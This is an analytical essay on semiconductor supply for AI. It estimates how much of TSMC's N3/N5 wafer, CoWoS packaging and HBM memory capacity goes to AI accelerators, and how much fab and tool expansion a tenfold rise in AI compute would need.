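Patel reasonably objects to comparing chips at 16 bits, because Nvidia designed the A100 for that format, Hopper (the H100's generation) for 8 bits and Rubin mostly for 4 and 6. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles an H100's speed, but Nvidia's figures for a 40,000-GPU data center imply that it more than quadruples Rubin's. Measured at 8 bits, Rubin does about twice as many operations per transistor as Blackwell. So Nvidia's designers were still finding large gains in 2026, but they gave up some potential 16-bit speed to get them.

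The peak inference speed of Nvidia's best chip rose about 5,000-fold from the K20X in 2012 to the B200. Dally attributes the gain to five factors, which multiply to 4,800: 32 from using numbers with fewer bits, 12.5 from complex instructions such as those of tensor cores, 3 from better manufacturing processes, 2 from sparsity and 2 from larger dies.

His factor for processes probably understates what the fabs contributed. The B200 has 29 times as many transistors as the K20X on about three times the silicon area, so density rose roughly tenfold. Designers could not have fitted so many matrix units on a 28-nanometer die. Even so, fabs alone would have delivered only a small part of the 5,000-fold gain.

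### Which gains can happen again

Tensor cores have already removed most of the instruction overhead. By Dally's figures, what remains uses 16 to 22 percent as much energy as the arithmetic, so eliminating it would reduce energy use by less than a fifth. Making the matrix unit larger does not necessarily help either. When Jouppi and colleagues modeled a TPU with a 512-by-512 grid, average performance fell slightly. A 600-by-600 matrix takes nine passes through the original grid and only four through the larger one, but each of those four takes four times as long, and much of the larger grid does no useful work.

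Number formats can't shrink much further. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Some networks tolerate 2-bit numbers, which have only four possible values, but designers would probably need more elaborate scale factors, and those take up memory. Designers have also nearly finished removing graphics circuits, and dies reached the maximum size that lithography allows with the V100.

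Designers can still add dies to a package and chips to a rack. Extra dies make each GPU faster, but each die takes up wafer area, so adding them does not increase the computing power obtained from a wafer. Newer process nodes do, and TSMC continues to introduce them, though Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, compared with 2.6 times for the A100.

Memory has to improve as well, or the extra arithmetic speed goes unused. Nvidia promised 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for Rubin and later reduced the figure to 19.2, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Rubin can do about 1,800 four-bit operations for each byte it reads, up from 1,250 for the rack version of Blackwell. Programs that reuse each byte only a few times will therefore gain much less from Rubin than its arithmetic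 speed suggests.

Dally was more optimistic in late 2024. He expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10 to 100 times from more efficient models. The hardware estimate is plausible if it includes links and memory, which designers have more room to improve than the multipliers. A tenfold gain would still be far below the 1,250-fold gain he calculated for the previous 12 years.

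### What an accelerator needs besides a processor wafer

Google's first TPU was easy to manufacture. It was a single die of modest size, made on a mature process. It used the same kind of memory as an ordinary server and plugged into a server slot meant for a disk drive. A company with spare wafers could have made more of them fairly quickly.

Today's accelerators require more than the fab capacity used to make gaming chips. With the formula and defect density used earlier, one wafer yields about 31 good RTX 5090 dies. Each goes into a conventional package, which the card's maker solders to a circuit board with separate GDDR7 memory chips. A wafer of Rubin dies supplies 13 or 14 GPUs, which need about 108 HBM stacks containing some 1,300 memory dies. Each GPU also needs an interposer, and at Rubin's size the interposers together take up roughly another whole wafer.

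Using ordinary memory would avoid some of these demands. It holds three or four times as many bits per wafer as HBM, and its slower speed might not matter for AI agents that work unattended for hours. Patel doubts this would work well, because the processor would sit idle waiting for data, and customers with the most valuable tasks pay for speed.

In August 2026, Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, with much less HBM because the memory was in short supply, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). Customers may then need more GPUs to hold the same large model, which would increase demand for processor wafers and packaging.

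## How much of the world's chip capacity already goes to AI?

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI accelerators used about 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only 10 to 12 percent of its most advanced processor wafers. In 2026 they outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. By one estimate, AI chips now take up more than half the output of TSMC's N3 node, and phone makers are moving their best chips to N2.

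### Epoch AI's component study

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated how many N5- and N3-family processor wafers and how much HBM and CoWoS packaging Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. Chipmakers do not publish these quantities, so Epoch estimated how many accelerators each company produced, multiplied that number by the amount of each component in an accelerator, and divided the result by an estimate of world supply.

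Epoch estimates the supply of processor wafers from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch assumes TSMC has 90 percent of world capacity, so the world total for that quarter is about 445,000. Repeating the calculation for all four quarters and both node families gives about 3.8 million wafers for the year.

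On the demand side, the calculation for processor wafers is

wafers = GPUs ÷ (GPUs per wafer before losses × die yield × packaging yield)

If a wafer has enough good dies for 13.5 GPUs, as calculated earlier, and 95 percent of packages work, a million GPUs need about 78,000 wafers.

Epoch measured the HBM market in dollars, dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. It checked the results against published totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. For CoWoS, it took analysts' estimates of year-end capacity and assumed steady growth in between.

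Sales figures alone would miss many chips that had been made but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, some of it half-finished. It also had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to Reuters, and US export rules had stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a slower model for China. All of these had used wafers, memory and packaging, so Epoch AI added them to demand. It also counted each component in the quarter when manufacturers used it, not when the finished accelerator was sold.

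Almost every input is uncertain. An N3 wafer, for example, might cost anywhere from $17,000 to $22,000. Epoch therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the shares 10,000 times, each time picking a random value for every input from its plausible range. The published estimate is the median result, with a range that covers the middle 90 percent. Because nobody can use more than the total supply, the simulation also provides a check on the model. For 2025 as a whole, demand exceeded supply in almost none of the runs for CoWoS and in about 5 percent of them for HBM.

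Epoch first found that the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS and HBM and about 12 percent of advanced wafers. Its more recent results put their share at 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced wafers. Both wafer percentages imply that the four companies used roughly 400,000 wafers, but the first is a share of the 3.2 to 3.5 million made from about September 2024 to August 2025, and the second is a share of the larger output of calendar 2025.

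The study understates AI's share because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories and the chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei, which Epoch AI does not yet track. It also infers the number of accelerators from company revenue and relies on estimated die yields. Its figures differ modestly from those other analysts have published. Epoch's N3 wafer counts for 2025 are 4 to 13 percent above SemiAnalysis's, and its estimate of CoWoS wafers for Google is 81,000, while JP Morgan's is 96,000 and may include other companies' chips. Errors of that size could not explain the difference between AI's 10 percent share of wafers and its 90 percent share of HBM.

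### Why packaging and memory were the limits in 2025

AI chip designers can get more processor wafers by outbidding phone makers. But they already used almost all of the HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, so they could get more only as fast as suppliers added new lines. Epoch concluded that these two components were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

A high share does not always mean scarcity, though. Epoch measures AI's CoWoS use as a share of packaging capacity, so a figure near 100 percent means the lines were almost full. It measures AI's HBM use as a share of memory makers' sales, which would be high even if half the production lines were idle. Better evidence of an HBM shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, and that Nvidia said it was ordering early to secure components with long delivery times.

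At first, CoWoS was in shorter supply than HBM. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines quickly, and the designers' share was between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly figure is less reliable than the annual one because Epoch assigns most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to a single quarter, but the share clearly rose.

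HBM became scarce mainly because each accelerator needed more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a Blackwell Ultra has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, and its share of the market rose from 46 to 69 percent. Some of that growth came at the expense of Chinese companies. After US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, American designers could buy much of the HBM that China no longer could. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the controls, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in that December alone.

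### How fast CoWoS has grown

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew roughly fivefold in two years, according to the estimates Epoch used. It was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2026 kept rising. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expected 88,000 wafers a month. A year later TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packaging companies. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the most recent figures, about 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. TSMC does not confirm such numbers, which mostly come from suppliers and investors, but they agree fairly well.

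Packaging lines can grow this fast because they need no EUV tools. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that their equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. A new fab takes years to build. The table shows, in thousands of wafers a month, how much faster CoWoS has grown than the processor nodes.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026, expected | 2027, expected |
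|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 65–75 | 120–140 | At least 200 |
| N3 | 120–130 | 180 | 210 by midyear |
| N2 | Just starting | 90–100 | 110 by midyear |

Analysts disagree about whether CoWoS is still a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis described it as "tight but easing" in March 2026. In June TrendForce put the shortfall at about 20 percent and expected it to halve by the end of the year. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October TSMC was reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20 percent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which suggests that customers were still competing for capacity. CoWoS does seem to be easing relative to N3, because TSMC plans its packaging lines around the number of wafers it expects to have and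 has no reason to build lines for dies it can't make.

### The N3 shortage of 2026

Until 2025, N3 was used mostly for phone and PC chips. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel used it too. Epoch thought Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined.

The AI companies then all increased their demand for N3 at about the same time. Nvidia moved to N3 with Rubin, Amazon moved with Trainium 3, and Google greatly increased its orders for the seventh-generation TPU. The conventional processors in Nvidia's Rubin racks also use N3, as do the chips that connect the racks. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

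TSMC had expanded its N3 capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, but demand still exceeded supply, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, reported that TSMC had told suppliers to expect 180,000 wafers a month at the end of the year and 210,000 by mid-2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed expectations that N3 prices would rise by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026 and another 5 to 10 percent in 2027.

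When Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer only perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026, according to Patel. Nvidia had placed firm orders earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei as saying on an earnings call that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck, and that they had planned their power supplies years before.

TSMC has found ways to get more output from its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run at more than 100 percent of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was sending wafers to other fabs for some layers. TSMC had no cleanroom space left for more tools. An additional N3 fab that it announced in October 2026 will start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

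### How 12 percent became 60 percent

Epoch's estimate of 12 percent and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60 percent cover different things, so comparing them overstates how much AI's share of wafers grew in a year. Epoch's estimate covers N5 and N3 together in 2025, when most accelerators still used N5. SemiAnalysis's covers only N3 the following year, when most new accelerators moved to it. SemiAnalysis also counts the processors and network chips in AI servers, which Epoch leaves out.

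A rough calculation makes the two figures comparable. If N3 capacity rises steadily from about 125,000 wafers a month to 180,000 during 2026, TSMC will make about 1.8 million N3 wafers that year, of which about 1.1 million will go to AI. If N5 output stays near its 2025 level of 2.4 million, those AI wafers are about 26 percent of the combined total. The true share is higher because this count leaves out AI chips made on N5, including Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. AI's share of advanced wafers therefore probably more than doubled in a year, even allowing for the broader definition.

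TSMC's accounts show the same trend but are a poor measure of AI's share of chip capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 66 percent of revenue and smartphones 22 percent, according to TSMC (2026). The high-performance computing category includes chips for PCs and ordinary servers, and AI chips earn more per wafer than many others.

### What phones can still give up

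Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue has fallen for years, but TSMC has lost little of its phone business. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 46 percent in 2020 and 29 percent in 2025. Total revenue grew from about $45 billion to $122 billion over the same period, so phone revenue rose from about $21 billion to $35 billion, though some of the increase came from higher wafer prices. Until 2025, then, AI chip companies grew mainly by taking most of TSMC's new capacity, and much less by taking wafers from phone makers.

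In 2026 phone makers began to give up wafers as well. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phones would use 437,000 N3 wafers that year and calculated what AI designers could make with some of them:

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra seventh-generation TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 25% | 109,000 | 700,000 | 1.5 million |

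The larger transfer equals about 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, less than half the 13.5 that a wafer could supply if it were used only for the GPU's two large dies. This is most likely because the estimate also covers the other N3 chips in a Rubin rack. Patel's figures are consistent with this explanation. He says a gigawatt of Rubin data centers needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, so 109,000 wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts.

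Two gigawatts of computing is about a tenth of the roughly 20 gigawatts the United States alone was adding in 2026. Even if phone makers gave up all 437,000 wafers, AI would gain only about 8 gigawatts.

Some of those wafers will become available because people buy fewer phones. Phone companies had ordered chips expecting sales to grow by a few percent in 2026. By March SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would instead fall by a little over 10 percent, because expensive memory was pushing up the price of phones. A 10 percent cut in phone wafers would free enough N3 capacity for about 0.8 gigawatts.

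The other way to free N3 is to move phone chips to N2. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported that phone makers were already doing this in 2026, more to escape the crowded N3 lines than to improve performance. The move reallocates existing N3 lines to AI designers, but only because TSMC has built new N2 lines for the phone chips. N2 is also in short supply, and *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) reported that phone chip companies may have to divide their products between nodes through 2027. AI designers want N2 as well. AMD uses it for the compute dies of its MI400 accelerator, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to get only 48 percent of N2, after taking more than half of every new TSMC node for a decade.

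### Gaming cards

Nvidia's gaming cards still use N5, so their wafers could make Blackwell GPUs but not Rubins. Nvidia does not publish how many wafers the cards use, but its gaming revenue was $16.0 billion in fiscal 2026. If the chips sold for $350 on average and the average die measured 300 mm², Nvidia sold about 46 million chips and used about 330,000 wafers. Both averages are guesses, and the revenue includes some chips that Samsung makes. Still, gaming may use nearly as many advanced wafers as the four AI designers did in 2025.

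Those wafers could in theory produce about 4.4 million Blackwell GPUs. With 288 gigabytes of HBM each, the GPUs would need extra HBM equal to about 30 percent of SemiAnalysis's forecast of total HBM demand in 2026. They would also need more CoWoS packaging.

It is unclear how much wafer capacity Nvidia has moved from gaming chips to AI chips. The last quarterly gaming revenue it reported, $3.7 billion, was slightly below that fiscal year's average of $4.0 billion. But one quarter is weak evidence, and a memory shortage could explain a decline as easily as a shortage of wafers. Memory makers produce the GDDR7 in gaming cards on the same kind of lines as other DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, and those lines were also short of capacity in 2026.

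### Turning ordinary memory into HBM

HBM is a type of DRAM, so its makers can produce more of it on lines that now make memory for phones and PCs. Each gigabyte of HBM they make this way means giving up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, or nearly four for HBM4, according to Chiam and colleagues. This is because HBM dies need space for thousands of vertical connections, and stacking them causes further losses. If each of 12 dies has a 99 percent chance of surviving stacking, only 89 percent of stacks will work.

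SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of 2026 DRAM demand, measured in gigabytes. It needs roughly a quarter of the DRAM wafers because it takes up more wafer area per gigabyte than other DRAM.

Chiam and colleagues also estimated that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026's HBM demand, measured in gigabytes. This overstates how much HBM could be made instead, because the same wafers would hold only a third or a quarter as many gigabytes of HBM. The last column of the table corrects for this.

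| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary memory freed, millions of terabytes | Share of all DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 6.9 | 14% | 40–53% |

SemiAnalysis thought that a fall of 10 to 15 percent was most likely and that memory makers had already planned for it. If so, existing HBM forecasts would already include the freed capacity.

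Memory makers also had less reason than before to convert production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable, but by March 2026 the price of ordinary DRAM had risen so far that its profit margins matched or exceeded those on HBM sold under existing contracts. AI chip designers would have to offer higher prices in the 2027 contracts to get memory makers to convert more lines.

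AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each CPU in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. There is one CPU for every two GPUs, so each GPU has 768 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM alongside its 288 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM takes four times as much wafer area per gigabyte, the HBM in a rack takes only about 1.5 times as much wafer area as the ordinary DRAM. A memory maker that converted too many server DRAM lines to HBM would leave the same racks short of ordinary DRAM.

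This competition raises prices for consumers. Suppose a $500 phone contains $50 of memory. If the price of memory doubles and the manufacturer passes on only the extra cost, the phone's price rises by 10 percent. In the spring of 2026, Patel expected memory prices to double or triple again. Buyers of cheap phones and PCs would probably be affected most, since memory makes up a larger share of the cost of those devices.

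### Is there anything left to move?

Patel argues that the shift of chip capacity from consumer devices to AI is essentially over. Phones and PCs once used most of the semiconductor industry's capacity, and AI could grow by taking some of it. Now, he says, Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and AI can't take any more capacity from consumer devices.

His own firm's forecasts suggest that this is a little early for processor wafers. If N3 capacity reaches 210,000 wafers a month in mid-2027 and stays there, TSMC will make about 2.4 million N3 wafers that year, up from 1.8 million in 2026. At an 86 percent share, AI would get about 2.1 million, a million more than in 2026. New and converted lines would provide about 600,000 of the additional wafers. The other 400,000, or about two-fifths of AI's growth, would still be reallocated from phones, PCs and other existing users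 of N3.

After that, Patel is nearly right about N3. The remaining 14 percent of N3 capacity would be about 340,000 wafers a year, enough for 6 gigawatts of Rubin chips. Taking all of it would give AI a one-time increase of only a sixth in its N3 supply.

These forecasts may well change. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to overtake Apple on N3 by the last quarter of 2027, but two months later SemiAnalysis's new estimates for N3 implied it would happen much sooner.

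N5 is a larger reserve. TSMC was already converting some N5 lines to N3 in August 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). This saves cleanroom space and some tools, but a converted line makes fewer wafers because each N3 wafer needs more processing. According to EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026*, TrendForce expected all of TSMC's capacity at N5 and newer nodes to stay full through the end of 2026, so each conversion takes wafers from an existing customer.

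TSMC also has reasons not to give all its capacity to AI. According to Patel, it prefers to supply makers of conventional processors first because it considers their business steadier than AI accelerators. Apple's orders are predictable up to three years ahead, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67 percent of A14, the node TSMC plans for 2028. If TSMC dropped Apple in 2027 and demand for AI then fell, it might struggle to sell that node's capacity.

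The amount AI could gain by taking wafers from other products has dropped quickly. In 2025 the four AI designers could in principle have multiplied their wafer supply by eight to ten by taking every N5 and N3 wafer in the world. In 2026 doing the same would multiply it by less than four, and phone and PC makers would have to use N2 or nodes older than N5.

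## Does ten times more AI compute need ten times more fabrication?

Ten times more AI compute has so far needed much less than ten times more fabrication, because better chips supplied part of each increase and AI companies took a growing share of the world's wafers. As that share rises, each further tenfold increase in compute needs a larger expansion of the fabs, but the expansion has to be more than tenfold only when there is a deadline. For example, multiplying the installed stock of AI chips by ten within a year would require raising yearly chip output more than tenfold, and could require an even larger increase in the output of chipmaking tools.

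### What a year's output depends on

The AI compute that fabs produce in a year is the product of four numbers:

yearly AI compute = total wafers × AI's share × good chips per wafer × compute per chip

New fabs raise the total number of wafers, and reallocation raises AI's share of them. Higher yields give more good chips per wafer. Better designs, newer nodes and shorter number formats raise the compute per chip. Output rises tenfold when the growth factors of these four quantities multiply to ten, so a 78 percent increase in each would be enough. The *Compute Forecast* from the AI 2027 scenario uses two factors, chip production and chip efficiency.

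Growth in 2025 shows how the factors combine. By Epoch AI's figures, world output of N5 and N3 wafers rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million, or 1.53 times. The share used by the four largest AI designers rose from 7.1 to about 10 percent, or 1.41 times. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that newly installed AI compute was 2.7 times as large as in 2024, in H100 equivalents. The other two factors together must then have grown about 1.25 times:

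1.53 × 1.41 × 1.25 ≈ 2.7

The calculation is rough, but AI's wafer supply grew about 2.2 times that year, so extra wafers contributed much more than better chips.

The result also depends on which wafers count as "total". Shipments of all silicon wafers grew only 5.4 percent in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook*. Most wafers go through older lines that cannot make accelerators or their memory. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates world capacity at about 16 million wafers a month, of which only about 5 million are memory or processor wafers at 4 nanometers and below, according to Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026).

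### Falling slack

Suppose AI uses 1.2 of every 100 relevant wafers, a tenth of the share in Epoch's first estimate for 2025. Suppose also that chips do not improve and that other products keep using the remaining 98.8 wafers. For ten times the compute, AI needs 12 wafers, so the total rises to 110.8. Another tenfold increase raises AI's use to 120 wafers and the total to 218.8, and a third raises AI's use to 1,200 and the total to 1,298.8.

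In general, the required growth in total capacity is

growth = s × (10 / k − 1)

where s is AI's share of wafers at the start and k is the improvement in compute per wafer. The table applies this to three successive tenfold rises.

| Tenfold rise | AI's share afterward, same chips | Extra capacity, same chips | Extra capacity, compute per wafer doubles each time | Extra capacity, compute per wafer triples each time |
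|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| Second | 55% | 97% | 23% | 9% |
| Third | 92% | 490% | 93% | 28% |

After three tenfold rises, yearly AI compute is 1,000 times as large. The fabs make 13 times as many wafers if compute per wafer stays the same, 2.5 times as many if it doubles with each rise, and 1.4 times as many if it triples with each rise.

The formula also gives an upper limit. If AI already uses every wafer and chips do not improve, capacity must grow by 900 percent, to ten times its current level. A tenfold rise in yearly output can need more than that only if chips get worse or yields fall. But the amount of new construction grows quickly. With the same chips, each tenfold rise needs ten times as many additional wafers as the one before, so the ease of past growth is a poor guide to how hard the next one will be.

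By 2026 AI was using roughly 26 percent of N5 and N3 wafers, a share between those in the second and third rows of the table. Another tenfold rise in AI compute would need 3.3 times the total capacity with the same chips, or 1.6 times if compute per wafer tripled.

Capacity for parts with few users outside AI has to grow almost in proportion to AI. TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will have grown 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, according to Newswav's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*. TSMC also expects its capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging technology, to grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. Four years at that rate multiply capacity by at least 10.5. TSMC did not have to multiply its processor capacity by ten, because AI started with a small share of it.

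Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how AI could accelerate economic growth, said in 2023 that chipmakers could raise AI chip output more than tenfold by redirecting existing fabs (*Intelligence Explosion, Primate Evolution, Robot Doublings, & Alignment*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel). In 2021, Nvidia provided less than 10 percent of TSMC's revenue, and most of Nvidia's chips were not for AI. Shulman added that society could redirect its resources into AI only once, after which progress might slow to the pace of general economic growth.

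### Ten times the stock or ten times the output

"Ten times more AI compute" may mean the chips installed in data centers rather than the chips that fabs make in a year. The two can grow at different rates. Suppose a year's output equals half the installed stock. To multiply the stock by ten, companies must add nine times what they have now, which is 18 years of output at the current rate. To supply that many chips in one year, fabs would have to make 18 times as many as they do now.

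The multiple falls quickly as the deadline moves back. If output jumps to a new level and stays there for T years, the required jump is 18/T:

| Time allowed | Required output, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 times |
| 2 years | 9 times |
| 5 years | 3.6 times |

Growing the stock of chips tenfold over five years requires much less than ten times the annual output. Replacing retired chips raises the required output, but only slightly over one year. If a fifth of the original chips wear out or become too costly to run during the year, the required output rises from 18 times the earlier level to 18.4 times.

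Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025, so chips added that year provided two-thirds of the total at the end of it. Multiplying that total by ten during 2026 would have required adding 13.5 times as much compute as in 2025.

No forecaster expects ten times more AI compute to need ten times more fabrication. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If additions kept growing at the recent rate, total capacity would pass ten times its end-2025 level in the first half of 2028. AI 2027 forecast slower growth, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25 times a year.

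When output grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, so a tenfold increase in the stock comes with a tenfold increase in output. The 18-fold figure applies instead to a sudden acceleration, such as a government or company might attempt if AI became far more valuable within a few months.

### Ten times the tools

The same calculation applies to toolmakers, whose yearly output is smaller relative to the installed base. Dylan Patel estimates that chipmakers have about 275 EUV tools and receive about 70 a year, or about a quarter of the installed base. Multiplying that base by ten would mean adding 2,475 tools. Doing so over five years would take 495 tools a year, about 7 times present deliveries, and doing so in one year would take about 35 times present deliveries.

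"Far more than ten times" is most clearly true in this sense. A fab with ten times the tools can make ten times as many wafers every year, but toolmakers must first build those tools, and the faster the expansion, the more toolmaking capacity it requires.

A tenfold rise in AI compute does not necessarily require a tenfold rise in tools, however. If chips stay the same and the number of EUV tools grows in proportion to total capacity, the three rises in the earlier table need about 30, 300 and 3,000 extra tools. ASML, at 70 tools a year, would need five months to deliver the first set, four years for the second and 42 years for the third. Better chips or faster tools would shorten all three periods, and a new machine can print more wafers an hour than an old one.

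Shulman estimated that doubling an industry in a single year could raise the capital cost per unit about tenfold, because most of the return on a new factory would have to come from that year's output. Normally, a company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production and the cost of its equipment over five. He was discussing an economy in which AI directs robots and factories, and he thought that mass production and the removal of labor costs could offset the increase.

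For AI chips, the increase might be affordable even without those savings. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, estimated that about $6 billion of fab spending buys enough capacity to make chips for one gigawatt every year. That is $0.6 billion per gigawatt before interest if the spending is spread over ten years, or $6 billion if it is all charged to the first year. The extra $5.4 billion would add about 11 percent to the cost of a gigawatt of data center, which Dylan Patel (no relation) puts at roughly $50 billion. The fab estimate is rough and leaves out the cost of expanding the toolmakers, but it suggests that the time needed to build tools and fabs is a greater obstacle than their price.

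### The wafers in a gigawatt

An AI data center needs several kinds of wafer, which percentages of total capacity don't show. Dylan Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Almost three-quarters of these wafers are for memory. The gigawatt includes the power for cooling and networking.

He also expects companies to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2026. The table shows how many wafers a month would be needed to add 30 gigawatts a year, and ten times as much, if all of it were Rubin. Much of the 2026 capacity is not Rubin, but this assumption gives a common basis for comparison.

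| Wafer type | 30 GW a year | 300 GW a year | Present capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 138,000 | 1,375,000 | 160,000–175,000 |
| N5 | 15,000 | 150,000 | About 200,000 |
| DRAM | 425,000 | 4,250,000 | About 2,000,000 |

The N3 capacity is TechNode's figure for the second quarter of 2026, and the N5 capacity is Epoch AI's estimate of average output in 2025.

Estimates of DRAM capacity vary more. A director at SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, expects capacity to grow 4.8 percent a year to about 2 million wafers a month by 2030, according to SemiWiki (2026). That implies roughly 1.7 million in 2026. TrendForce relayed a report that OpenAI wanted 900,000 wafers a month, nearly 40 percent of world output, which implies a total of about 2.3 million. It also relayed plans that would give Samsung and SK Hynix a combined 1.25 million or so in the second half of 2026. With Micron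 and the Chinese makers added, 2 million is a reasonable round estimate of world capacity.

Building 300 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year would take about eight times today's N3 capacity and about twice today's DRAM capacity. The N3 wafers would total 16.5 million a year, more than the 15.0 million wafers of all kinds that Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* reports TSMC shipped in 2025. The DRAM wafers would slightly exceed the world's entire 300 mm memory capacity, including the flash memory used for storage, which SEMI (2026) puts at 4.1 million wafers a month.

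TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 lines together should make around 470,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Supplying 300 gigawatts would take about 1.5 million N3 and N5 wafers a month, just over three times as many. Comparing that requirement with N3 capacity alone would overstate the shortfall, because designers are also moving to N2.

### An independent estimate

Bernstein estimated that Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to produce chips for one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI computing a year, would need 7 to 18 million wafers a month, mostly for HBM, according to Wallstreetcn. That is 84,000 to 216,000 wafers per gigawatt. Dylan Patel's total of 231,000 is just above that range.

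Tom's Hardware reported that Bernstein's estimate consists of 22.4 million GPU wafers, 2.7 million CPU wafers and 15.8 million HBM wafers a year. The HBM figure is almost certainly monthly, because only then do the parts add up to about 18 million wafers a month, which matches the top of Bernstein's range, 358 fabs each making 50,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware treated the HBM figure as yearly when it calculated that Terafab would need about 12 memory fabs. With a monthly figure and the same other assumptions, Terafab would need about 150.

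With that correction, the memory estimates are close. Bernstein's high case is about 190,000 HBM wafers per gigawatt, and Patel's estimate is 170,000 DRAM wafers. For processors, Bernstein estimates about 25,000 wafers per gigawatt and Patel estimates 61,000. Bernstein left out networking and optical chips, which explains at least part of the gap.

Slack also matters at the larger scale of Bernstein's figures. Bernstein put current production at about 20 gigawatts a year, so a terawatt a year would be a 50-fold increase. Yet even its high estimate of the wafers needed, 18 million a month, is only 3.6 times the existing relevant capacity of 5 million.

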